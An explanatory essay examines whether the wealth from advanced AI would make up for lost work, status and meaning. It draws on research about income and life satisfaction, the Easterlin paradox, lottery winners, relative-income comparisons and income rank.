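# Human wellbeing and status in a world shared with vastly more capable AI

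## What is the worry, and what would count as an answer?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make people far richer, but it may also mean that, for the first time, other people no longer need their work and other minds are more capable than theirs. Whether the wealth would make up for these losses is a question for economists who study income and happiness, psychologists who study status and work, and philosophers who ask whether a comfortable life can still lack something. Most of the research they draw on began long before anyone had AI in mind.

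Abundance is a state in which AI and robots make most goods and services so cheap that ordinary people can consume many times what they do now. A translator living in abundance might have eight times today's income but no job that anyone needs done. Machines translate and play the piano better than the translator does, and they give the translator's children sounder advice. The translator is healthy, safe and financially secure. Is the translator better off than today? The transition, meaning the period in which AI takes over most economically valuable work, could put billions of people in roughly this position if they survive it and share in its gains.

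### From Keynes to the present promises

The British economist John Maynard Keynes raised nearly the same question in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which he first gave as a talk in 1928. He expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to rise four- to eightfold within a century. Machines would put people out of work along the way, but he considered this a temporary phase of maladjustment.

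Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only if meeting those needs puts them above others. Economic growth can satisfy absolute needs, but it may never satisfy relative ones, because the standard people measure themselves against rises with everyone's income.

Keynes dreaded what would happen once people no longer had to struggle for subsistence. That struggle had shaped human instincts, so a species that had won it would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He pointed to two groups already free of the struggle: the wives of well-off men, whose wealth had taken away their household tasks, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed badly at living without duties or ties. He offered only his own impression of each group. His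 remedy was to share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would satisfy most people for a long time. Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, called Keynes's forecast about work "far off the mark", so the adjustment Keynes feared still lies ahead, if it comes at all.

Elon Musk, whose companies build AI and robots, has renewed the promise with a shorter timetable. In July 2026 he said that money would not matter by 2036, because machines would produce more than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He has also claimed that within ten years AI and robots will do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human (Robertson 2026, *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*). But he has not been consistent about jobs. After a White House meeting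 in September he again foresaw an "age of abundance", but said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*).

Others in the industry attach conditions. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic thinks a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably call for long-term income support, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI now wants citizens to own a stake in AI-driven wealth as well as receive cash. All of these people build AI or invest in it, and they are arguing about money, which the translator already has.

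In 2025 the economist Betsey Stevenson asked, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, whether the income from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive tasks) would make people happier, and where they would find meaning without work. She answered that satisfaction rises with income but meaning has no clear link to it, so people cannot count on wealth to protect their sense of purpose. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, fellow economist Marinescu agreed that governments would find lost pay easier to replace than lost purpose. She doubted that machines would take most jobs in the medium run, because physical work done in person remains expensive to automate. She also noted that women's life satisfaction fell over several decades even as their economic position improved. She suggested that this happened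 because norms changed, and women now expect themselves to succeed both at work and at home.

### Satisfaction, mood and meaning

Whether the translator is "better off" depends partly on what one asks. The guidance now written for national statistical offices, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), separates three components of wellbeing and recommends measuring all of them. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

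- **Life satisfaction** is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) put it this way: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0 to 10. The question seeks a considered judgement and not a passing state of mind.
- **Daily mood**, or affect, is how a person felt over a short stretch of time. Interviewers ask how much of yesterday the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad. One person's yesterday may be odd, so the OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.
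- **Meaning in life** is a person's sense that their life has purpose or matters. The standard question asks, again from 0 to 10, how far people feel that the things they do are worthwhile.

Meaning is the vaguest of these ideas. In *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023) point out that it can refer to usefulness, which involves some good beyond one's own life, or to a sense of direction, which someone determined to get rich also has. The translator might keep a direction, such as mastering a difficult sonata, but lose all usefulness. A questionnaire that adds the two together would hide that loss, which is the change that matters most here. Some questionnaires also overlap with happiness. The Purpose in Life test includes an item on suicidal thoughts, so part of any correlation between its scores and satisfaction is built in.

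Life satisfaction and mood can diverge completely. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person went through the previous day episode by episode and rated positive feelings, such as "relaxed", and negative ones, such as "stressed", from 0 to 10. An episode's net mood is its average positive score minus its average negative score. The day's net mood is the average across episodes, weighted by each episode's share of waking time.

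The employees rated their life satisfaction at 7.1 and the unemployed at 4.6. Yet the net mood of the day was 4.23 for the employees and 4.24 for the unemployed, because two effects cancelled out. Unemployed people felt worse than employees during almost any given activity, which by itself would have lowered their day's mood by 0.45 points. But they did not spend six hours at work, which employees ranked among the least pleasant parts of their day, and this different use of time raised their mood by 0.46 points. Hoang and Knabe, in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, found in British time-use records from 2014–15 that the unemployed were also much less satisfied and enjoyed most activities less, but spent more hours on the enjoyable ones.

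So the translator could have pleasant days and still judge their life a failure. Knabe and colleagues suspect that unemployed people get used to their new routine but still see a job as part of a good life. If that is right, how people judge their lives when hardly anyone has a job would depend heavily on whether they still hold that view.

The choice of measure also changes which societies look successful. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 200,000 people in 22 countries and combined their answers to twelve questions on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security into a score out of 10. Indonesia came first, at 8.10. Sweden was in the middle, at 7.10, although the Harvard School of Public Health notes that it is regularly among the happiest countries on life evaluation alone. The score gives every question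 the same weight, and someone who cares more about meaning than about health could reasonably choose other weights.

### Compared with whom?

"Losing status to AI" can refer to three different comparisons, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to another.

The most familiar comparison is between a person and other people. Relative standing is where someone ranks against others in income, ability or esteem, and status is the esteem that others give for it. Keynes's relative needs belong here. If the translator, the plumber and the surgeon all become eight times richer, their income ranking stays the same. If the owners of AI companies become a thousand times richer, the gap between them and everyone else widens even though nobody is poorer, so this comparison depends heavily on how the gains are shared. The ranking could also change. Stevenson recalls that engines took away much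 of the standing that physical strength once brought and raised the rewards for thinking. AI could likewise take away much of the standing that people get from their intellect.

A person may also compare themselves with AI. The translator reads the machine's version of a poem and sees that it is better. This hurts if the machine has entered the translator's reference group, meaning the people or machines they compare themselves with. Otherwise it need not hurt, just as few runners mind that cars are faster. Stevenson fears that skill and effort will no longer signal a person's value once AI produces acceptable work quickly. If so, the machine's performance can also hurt the translator indirectly, by lowering them in other people's eyes.

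People may also compare humanity as a whole with AI. Someone could have a secure place among their neighbours, never compare themselves with a machine, and still mind that humans no longer make the important discoveries. Research on income rank can't tell us about this concern, because it compares people only with other people. Anyone who cites that research to show that superhuman AI will make people miserable must also assume that people will respond to AI much as they do to a richer neighbour.

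### What might go missing

People could lose three separate things. The first is rank, just described. The second is what a job gives besides pay, which psychologists call the latent functions of work: structured time, contact with others, shared goals, status and regular activity. The third is being needed, which means that something valuable would go undone, or be done worse, without one's effort.

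In ordinary life, people can have one of these without the other. A retired grandmother who looks after her grandchildren no longer has a job but is still needed. Stevenson describes nearly the reverse among American housewives in the middle of the twentieth century. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners had made much of their housework unnecessary, but standards of cleanliness rose, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on it. On Stevenson's reading, many of these women had plenty to do but lacked a compelling reason to do it, which the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. The case is only suggestive, because the same women also faced barriers to paid work and legal independence that could have made anyone unhappy.

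Marinescu connects the third loss to two problems described by the philosopher John Danaher. The "severance problem" is that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, which weakens their sense of achievement. The "agency problem" is that people lose chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues. Marinescu is more hopeful, and gives the example of Hirayama, the contented toilet cleaner in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*. She finds his life meaningful because of his attitude, not his particular job. But Hirayama cleans toilets that need cleaning. If a robot had already cleaned them, the same care would have helped nobody, and it is not obvious that he would have stayed content if he knew.

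The distinction matters for remedies. A choir with fixed rehearsals could restore much of the routine and company of a job, and a new sport could give people a new way to gain status, without making anyone needed. Satisfaction scores could not settle whether a life can have purpose when nothing depends on it, because that is partly a philosophical question. Harvey Lederman discusses it in a recent essay.

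### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence is correlational. In the German study, the employees lived in households with 2,974 euros a month, while the unemployed lived in households with 888. Of the employees, 55% had a degree, compared with 14% of the unemployed. Money and schooling could therefore explain part of the gap in satisfaction, and unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

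A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning, say, a monthly payment at random, so that the groups differ on average only in the payment. Marinescu cites a trial of guaranteed income by Miller and colleagues (2024) to support her view that extra money does not necessarily raise wellbeing in the long run. But trials are limited too, because they pay some people and not their neighbours, which raises a recipient's income and relative standing together, whereas abundance would raise almost everyone's income at once.

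A pattern among countries may also fail to hold among the people in them. Sameer and colleagues report that, across 171 findings, individuals who see more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied, but satisfaction tends to be lower in nations where people see more meaning.

Researchers often compare results from different scales by expressing effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores in a group are spread. On a 0-to-10 rating of life, *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* gives an SD of 1.93 for the United States and 1.58 for Denmark, so an effect of 0.1 SD is about 0.2 points in either country. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 54% of it. The German gap in life satisfaction, 2.5 points, is about 1.3 SDs if Germans' answers spread as widely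 as Americans' do, which is very large by the standards of this field.

Income needs a different treatment, because an extra thousand euros means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists therefore usually relate satisfaction to the logarithm of income, which makes equal percentage gains count equally:

satisfaction = a + b × log₂(income)

Here *a* is a constant and *b* is the number of points that go with each doubling of income. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 euros adds *b*, and so does going from 40,000 to 80,000, although the second step takes twice as much money. Keynes's fourfold to eightfold growth is two to three doublings. An extra thousand euros adds about ten times as many points for someone with a tenth of the income, so the total depends heavily on how AI's gains are shared. The formula cannot hold without limit, because the logarithm keeps rising and the answer scale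 stops at 10. Stevenson herself warns that the absence of a ceiling in present data does not mean there will never be one.

### Evidence about a world nobody has lived in

Researchers cannot observe people after the transition, but they can study people who share some part of the translator's situation: the unemployed, pensioners, heirs, recipients of guaranteed income, and chess players, whom computers can easily beat. Each group differs from the translator in a known way. Unemployed people lose their work while most people around them keep theirs, and they usually become poorer as well, so their misery probably overstates how unhappy people would be if everyone were out of work but had a good income. Pensioners' experience probably understates it, because they can look back on decades when others did need them.

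Such cases are most useful as evidence against sweeping claims. One large group that has stayed content without necessary work is enough to refute the claim that people cannot be content without it. A forecast of how most people would fare needs either several cases that have different flaws but support the same conclusion, or a reason to think that the flaw in a given case makes the effect look smaller than it is.

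An answer would have to state how widely people share the gains, which loss it concerns, and whether it is about satisfaction, mood or meaning. For satisfaction, one can at least try to compare the points gained from income with those lost through lower rank or idleness. But there is no agreed rate at which a gain in satisfaction makes up for a loss of meaning, and anyone who says whether abundance would be worth it has assumed such a rate.

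## How much would far greater wealth raise wellbeing?

For life satisfaction, economists usually answer with the logarithmic formula. Counting income in doublings makes it easy to read, but most published estimates use the natural logarithm, ln:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Each doubling of income adds about 0.69*b* points, because ln(2) is about 0.69. A tenfold rise adds 2.30*b*, and the translator's eightfold rise adds 2.08*b*. The size of the gain therefore depends on *b*, and estimates of *b* differ about tenfold according to who is compared with whom.

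*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimated this effect from the Gallup World Poll, which questioned 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents placed their lives on an imaginary ladder from step 0, the worst possible life for them, to step 10, the best. The last row of the table instead uses British, Australian and German surveys that asked the same people about their life satisfaction year after year.

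| Comparison | b | Income doubles | Income rises eightfold | Income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals worldwide, no adjustments | 0.57 | +0.39 | +1.18 | +1.31 |
| Individuals in the same country and year, adjusted for health, schooling, unemployment and marriage | 0.40 | +0.28 | +0.84 | +0.93 |
| Countries compared with each other | 0.75 | +0.52 | +1.57 | +1.73 |
| The same country over time | 0.62 | +0.43 | +1.29 | +1.42 |
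| The same person over time | 0.07–0.21 | +0.05–0.14 | +0.15–0.43 | +0.16–0.48 |

People in high-income countries rate their lives at 6.7 on average, with an SD of 1.94. If *b* is 0.40, eight times the income would raise the translator's rating by a little over 0.4 SD, enough to move from the middle of the population to above about two-thirds of it. That is a real but moderate gain. In the same data, people with a health problem that limits normal activities rate their lives 0.50 points lower, and making up for that would take about three and a half times the income.

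One possible reason the slope is so much smaller for the same person over time is that cheerful or energetic people both earn more and rate their lives higher, so comparisons between people exaggerate the effect of money. Another is that people's incomes vary from year to year and people misreport them. If people judge their lives by the income they expect in the long run, these fluctuations make the same-person slope look smaller than it is. Abundance would add little to satisfaction if the first explanation is right, but it could add most of what the upper rows suggest if the second is.

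### Beyond any income yet observed

A translator with $50,000 today would have $400,000 in a world of abundance, which is more than 99.9% of the Gallup respondents have after adjusting for household size. Only 1% of them have more than $75,000. Applying the formula to a whole society at that level means extrapolating well beyond nearly all the data.

Even where there are data, the line fits well only up to about $11,500, which covers the poorest three-quarters of respondents. Above that, most people give higher ratings than the line predicts. But the slope rises a little when Oparina and colleagues drop the richest and poorest 1% in each country, which would make sense if the very richest are less happy than the line predicts.

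An eightfold rise in income would leave the average well short of 10, the top of the answer scale. Starting from 6.7, the average would reach 10 at about 80 times today's income if *b* is 0.75, and at several thousand times if *b* is 0.40.

Extending the line also assumes that future income will buy the things that make rich people satisfied today. Machines could make medicine, travel and household help cheap, but they could not give everyone the house with the best view. If goods that only a few can have account for much of rich people's satisfaction, the line overstates how much abundance would raise satisfaction.

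### Does growth make a country happier?

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, yet Americans had not become happier in the long run as their country grew richer. If this "Easterlin paradox" holds in general, the translator would be happier if they alone became rich, but not if everyone else did too. Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their income against other people's, so raising everyone's income makes no one happier. People may also get used to what they have.

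*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends this view. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it moves with income in the short run even if growth has no lasting effect. O'Connor therefore wants researchers to estimate trends over at least ten years, preferably longer, and check whether happiness rose more in countries whose economies grew faster. Easterlin and O'Connor did this for up to 123 countries and found no significant relationship. Nigeria's GDP, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell.

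Stevenson and the economist Justin Wolfers have argued the opposite since 2008. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them. This is hard to reconcile with Easterlin's explanation. If people cared only about how they compare with their compatriots, richer countries should be no happier, and the slope between countries should be close to zero. In the table above, that slope is the steepest.

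O'Connor replies that this pattern could have arisen for historical reasons, even if income has no effect on happiness. The countries that industrialised first tended to have strong institutions and good schooling, and they were the first to introduce worker protections and a social safety net. Their people may be happier for those reasons.

The two sides also disagree about 13 formerly communist countries. Surveys there mostly began after communism collapsed, so they recorded income and happiness recovering together. Easterlin and O'Connor analyse these countries separately. *Debunking the Easterlin paradox again*, the critics' reply published by Brookings, questions that choice and maintains that the link between income and happiness holds without these countries. It also concedes that one could reasonably find the data too noisy to be convincing, but noisy data cannot prove that growth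 fails to raise satisfaction either. In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin answered that newer data again showed no significant positive relationship between the long-term trends in income and happiness, and that the critics had misinterpreted the paradox.

Even Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth each year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. But a century of extra growth at 1% multiplies income by only 2.7, so this estimate corresponds to a *b* of about 1, which is higher than anything in the table. With that slope, an eightfold rise in income would add about two points. This is the top of their range, not their best guess, but it shows that much of the apparent futility of growth comes from how slowly economies have grown.

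Oparina and colleagues partly agree with each side. In low-income countries, they find that ladder scores rise with growth. O'Connor disputes this too, because eleven years of annual data may mostly reflect booms and recessions. In high-income countries, their estimate of the slope for growth over time is 1.21, but the true slope could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 3, so growth might add nothing to wellbeing or a great deal. They also note that long-running surveys in the United States, Germany and Australia show no upward trend in wellbeing despite decades of growth.

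The answer depends partly on what counts as an effect of income. Richer countries also tend to have longer healthy lives, more social support, more personal freedom and less corruption. When Oparina and colleagues hold these conditions and generosity constant, the slope of wellbeing on income across high-income countries falls from 1.14 to 0.22, which is not statistically different from zero. Holding these conditions constant hides part of wealth's effect if wealth creates them. But if they have other causes, a country that AI makes rich will not get them automatically. AI might well lengthen healthy life, but it is less clear why it would give people more friends to rely on. Stevenson reports that Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, with most of the fall before the pandemic.

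### Is there an income beyond which money stops helping?

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000, although their evaluations of their lives kept rising with income. The two measured mood using more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt, for example, happy or worried during much of the previous day.

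Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. About 33,000 employed American adults rated how they felt on a continuous scale when prompted by their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average mood rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three attributed the conflict to the yes-or-no questions. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, so the questions could identify unhappy people but hardly distinguish contented people from delighted ones. In the phone data, mood levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. It kept rising with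 income for people in the middle, and rose even faster for the happiest. The three suggest that income above $100,000 does not relieve some miseries, such as bereavement or depression.

Even this smaller plateau may not exist. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the three had assumed a threshold at $100,000 instead of estimating one, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. The sample included too few people with incomes above $200,000 to determine the shape in that range.

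But even if mood keeps rising with income, it may rise very little. In the phone data, people with household incomes of $250,000 had a median mood only about five points higher, out of 100, than people with incomes of $15,000. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites time-use research in the United States and Germany that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

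Income and emotional wellbeing are more closely linked across countries than across individuals. *Economic development and emotional well-being* reports a correlation of 0.85 between GDP per head and average emotional wellbeing across 33 European countries, compared with 0.75 for life satisfaction. This does not mean that money has a large effect on each person's mood. National averages smooth out the personal differences that outweigh income in comparisons of individuals, and rich European countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

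CBS News reports that Killingsworth later found that people with assets of $3 million to $7.9 million were far more satisfied with their lives than people with six-figure incomes. So there is no good evidence that the translator's eightfold rise would reach a point where more money stops making one person more satisfied. But these millionaires live among people who are much poorer than they are.

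### What lottery winners report

Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides which players become rich. In the autumn of 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 players of two Swedish lotteries, five to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or about $230,000 at 2011 prices and exchange rates.

People who won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who won little or nothing, and the difference lasted more than ten years, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Most of the large winners had kept a substantial part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They were much more satisfied with their finances but no more satisfied with their health, friends or family. They also rated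 themselves slightly happier, but not by a statistically significant amount. The study had so few large winners that it could easily have missed a small effect on happiness.

The lottery results make the smallest slopes in the table look too low. When Oparina and colleagues compare individuals worldwide without adjustments, they find a gain in satisfaction of 0.4 points per doubling. They note that the Swedish effect is close to this, and that a study of identical twins in China gives a similar figure. Lottery winners are picked by chance, so their similar gain suggests that comparisons between people are not badly misleading. The effect also lasts, which counts against the idea that people always get used to money.

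But lotteries make the winners richer and not their neighbours, so they can't test how people's expectations would change if everyone had a fortune. Lindqvist suspects that satisfaction may be about "having what you think you can demand of life". A Swede who wins a fortune has more than Swedes normally expect, but if everyone had one, people might expect more.

### Meaning follows a different pattern

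People in richer countries tend to be more satisfied with their lives but less likely to see meaning in them. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2013) reports this pattern in a 2007 survey in which Gallup asked more than 140,000 people in 132 countries, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Rich countries also had higher suicide rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

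Religion seems to explain much of this. People in poor countries were more likely to say in the survey that religion was an important part of their daily lives. Once Oishi and Diener took religiosity into account, Stevenson writes, the negative relationship between income and meaning disappeared. Religion still played a role after they adjusted for education, fertility and individualism. So poverty does not seem to create meaning by itself. The survey compares countries in a single year, so it cannot show whether countries become less religious *because* they grow rich. If they do, abundance could weaken one of people's main sources of meaning, but if secular countries lost their religion for other reasons, greater wealth need not reduce anyone's sense of purpose.

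The newer Global Flourishing Study found a similar pattern. Harvard University reports that higher GDP per head appears to go with less meaning and purpose across the study's 22 countries, even though people in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly overall.

Within a single country, people with more money do seem to find slightly more meaning in life. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Stevenson reports that people with higher incomes tended to have more ikigai, but income was much more strongly related to life satisfaction. Volunteering and community activities mattered far more than income for ikigai, and people with low ikigai were much more likely to take little or no part in them. Low ikigai probably causes some of this lack of participation, since people who see little point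 in life may not feel like joining in.

Stevenson adds that pursuing income can crowd out volunteering, friendships and church. If so, free time could add more meaning to the translator's life than the extra money, provided the translator spends it with other people.

### Why the average depends on who gets the money

Even for satisfaction, where the case for money is stronger, a large rise in total income can produce a small average gain. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each, and AI raises their combined income eightfold, from $500,000 to $4 million. With *b* at 0.40, the formula gives very different results depending on how they share it:

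- If everyone's income rises eightfold, average satisfaction rises by 0.83 points.
- If nine people's incomes double and the tenth person takes the rest, the average rises by 0.41 points. The nine get only 13% of the new money, but that is enough for half of the possible gain.
- If one person takes all the new money, that person gains 1.7 points and the average rises by 0.17.
- If nine people lose their jobs and live on half their old income while the tenth takes everything else, the average *falls* by 0.08 points, although the group as a whole is eight times richer.

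In general:

average gain = b × (ln(growth in average income) − rise in L)

Here "growth" is the factor by which average income multiplies, and *L* is the mean log deviation, which measures inequality. *L* equals the logarithm of average income minus the average of everyone's log income, so it is zero when all incomes are equal. In the third case, *L* rises by 1.65, which cancels most of the 2.08 that eightfold growth contributes.

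The nine gain little in the third case because they get no money. This would be true even if nobody envied the rich or disliked inequality, and any harm from falling behind the tenth person would be additional.

Some evidence suggests that real economies behave like this. O'Connor cites research by Oishi and Selin Kesebir in which growth did not raise happiness when income inequality rose. Stevenson thinks the same mechanism may help explain why Americans have not become happier since the early 1990s, as the gains went disproportionately to people who were already rich. She also warns that the gains from growth can take a long time to be shared. In Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per head grew while real wages barely rose, so a typical person born at the start of the Industrial Revolution stopped working before seeing any benefit.

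The cheapest gains are in poor countries. People there place themselves at 4.5 on the ladder, compared with 6.7 in rich countries, and among individuals, each doubling of income goes with a similar rise in satisfaction in both. Raising someone's income from $2,000 to $16,000 should therefore add about as much satisfaction as raising the translator's from $50,000 to $400,000, at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Sharing AI's profits only among citizens of the countries that own the machines would miss most of these gains.

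## How much does wellbeing depend on having more than others?

The logarithmic formula counts only a person's own income. If people also measure their income against other people's, some of what the translator would gain by growing rich alone disappears when everyone grows rich. A second term captures this:

wellbeing = α ln(own income) + β ln(own income / reference income)

Reference income is the typical income of the reference group. The coefficient α is the effect of money on a person whatever others have, and β is the effect of being ahead of or behind them. Splitting the second logarithm gives a form that is easier to test:

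wellbeing = (α + β) ln(own income) − β ln(reference income)

Someone whose income rises while everyone else's stays the same gains wellbeing at the rate α + β. Surveys that compare people within one country measure roughly this sum, which Oparina and colleagues estimate at 0.40. If people compare themselves with the whole country, everyone in the survey has the same reference income, so these surveys cannot separate α from β.

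### Two ways to become ten times richer

Suppose everyone's income rises tenfold. The ratio of own income to reference income stays the same, so the β term does not change and the gain is α ln 10, or about 2.3α. Each person gains less than if only their own income had risen, but still gains as long as α is above zero.

Now suppose that the translator's income rises tenfold and the reference group's rises a hundredfold. The translator's income relative to theirs falls to a tenth of what it was:

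change = α ln 10 + β ln(1/10) = (α − β) ln 10

The translator ends up more satisfied if α is larger than β, just as satisfied as before if the two are equal, and less satisfied, despite having ten times the money, if β is larger. So the worry about relative standing depends on how large β is compared with α, and on whether the translator compares themselves with the people who get a hundred times richer.

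### Choosing between imagined worlds

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), the economist Sara Solnick and the public health researcher David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

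This choice can be used with the formula to estimate β relative to α. Moving from the first world to the second doubles a person's income, which adds α ln 2. It also takes them from earning twice what others earn to earning half, which subtracts β ln 4, or 2β ln 2. The first world is therefore better for anyone whose β is more than half their α. Since respondents split about evenly, the median respondent had a β of about half α. Such a person would still gain in the second case above, but only half as much as if everyone had become ten times richer.

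Solnick and Hemenway asked people to make the same kind of choice about other goods. Physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor were the most positional, meaning that people cared most about having more of them than others had. Vacation time was the least positional, and only about one person in five would rather have two weeks when others had one than four weeks when others had eight.

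Later surveys found a similar pattern. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a study of a random sample of Swedes, who cared a great deal about relative position in income and cars but not in leisure or car safety. In another study it quotes, relative position mattered more for houses and cars than for vacation and insurance, with income in between, though it still mattered considerably for vacation and insurance. One plausible reason is that neighbours can see a car but not its safety record or its owner's insurance policy. If these answers are a guide, extra free time is one of the safer benefits of abundance, because people can enjoy it even when everyone else has it too.

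Respondents were answering questions about imaginary worlds and may have read more into them than the researchers intended. Someone earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000 might wonder whether their employer was cheating them, or doubt that prices would stay the same. Praise from a supervisor is also an odd case, because people can't learn that they did well from praise that everyone receives.

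### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched Americans' reports of their happiness to average earnings where they lived. He found that people with the same income were less happy if their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. This means that β in the formula is about as large as α + β, so α is close to zero and general growth adds almost nothing to happiness. The survey returned to the same people some years later, so Luttmer could check that the pattern wasn't just the result of unhappy people moving to richer areas.

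But rich neighbours can affect people in other ways, for example by pushing up rents, and Luttmer could not assign neighbours at random. In *Inequality at Work* (2011), the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez randomised information instead. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, had put the pay of every state employee into a searchable database. The economists e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about it, then surveyed everyone about their jobs a few days later. Nobody's pay had changed, but the e-mail raised the share of people who had used the database from about 20% to almost 50%.

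After an e-mail told them where to look up their colleagues' pay, employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and work, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, a fifth more than among similar employees who did not get the e-mail. Nearly all of this came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. Employees paid above the median were no more satisfied than before.

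The 0.1 SD effect is an average over everyone who got the e-mail, most of whom did not look anything up because of it. If the whole effect came from the 28% who did, it was about 0.36 SD for them, though they were probably the people who cared most about relative pay. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the e-mail made people slightly less likely to answer. A dummy e-mail about a website that listed only top administrators' pay lowered the response rate just as much, so the news about colleagues' salaries was probably not the cause. The experiment measured satisfaction with work a few days later, not satisfaction with life over years.

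Norway's tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so anyone could see what anyone else earned. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The effect was larger among people with better internet access, as one would expect if the online records caused it.

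If the gap in life satisfaction was 100 before and 121 afterwards, the extra comparisons account for 21 of the 121, or about a sixth. Norwegians surely compared themselves with others before 2001 too, so a sixth is better read as a minimum for comparison's share of the gap.

### Rank or the size of the gap?

"Having less than others" can mean having many people above you or having a few people very far above you. The difference matters a great deal if AI makes a small group enormously rich. Suppose nine of the ten people on $50,000 rise to $100,000 and the tenth rises to $3.1 million. The group's average is now $400,000. If people compare themselves with the average, the nine have gone from level with it to a quarter of it, and they are worse off on balance if β is more than half of α. If people only count how many others are ahead, the nine have lost very little, because each has just one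 person above them.

Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) found in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* that, across 109 countries, the number of people with higher incomes than someone fits that person's wellbeing better than the size of the income gaps. They ranked more than 90,000 people in the Gallup World Poll from 0, the lowest income in their country, to 1, the highest. Moving from the bottom to the top was associated with a life rating 0.97 points higher. A translator who fell from the 70th percentile to the 40th would lose about 0.3 points on this estimate. They also tested whether people far above someone count for more than people just above. In most countries, the results were indistinguishable from everyone counting the same. However, these estimates varied widely from year to year, so they may have been too noisy to detect a moderate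 effect of distance.

An earlier finding fits the idea that life satisfaction depends on income rank. Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues report in *Inequality and social rank* that the same percentage rise in income goes with a larger increase in life satisfaction in more equal countries. Where incomes are close together, a small raise moves a person past many others.

The average rank in a country is always one half, so nothing can raise everyone's rank. The same is true of the ratio in the formula. If only rank mattered, abundance would not change average satisfaction, and the 2026 results are close to that case. With rank held constant, the slope on log income was just 0.07, so a tenfold rise in income went with only 0.16 points more satisfaction. Rank also predicted daily mood, which income did not.

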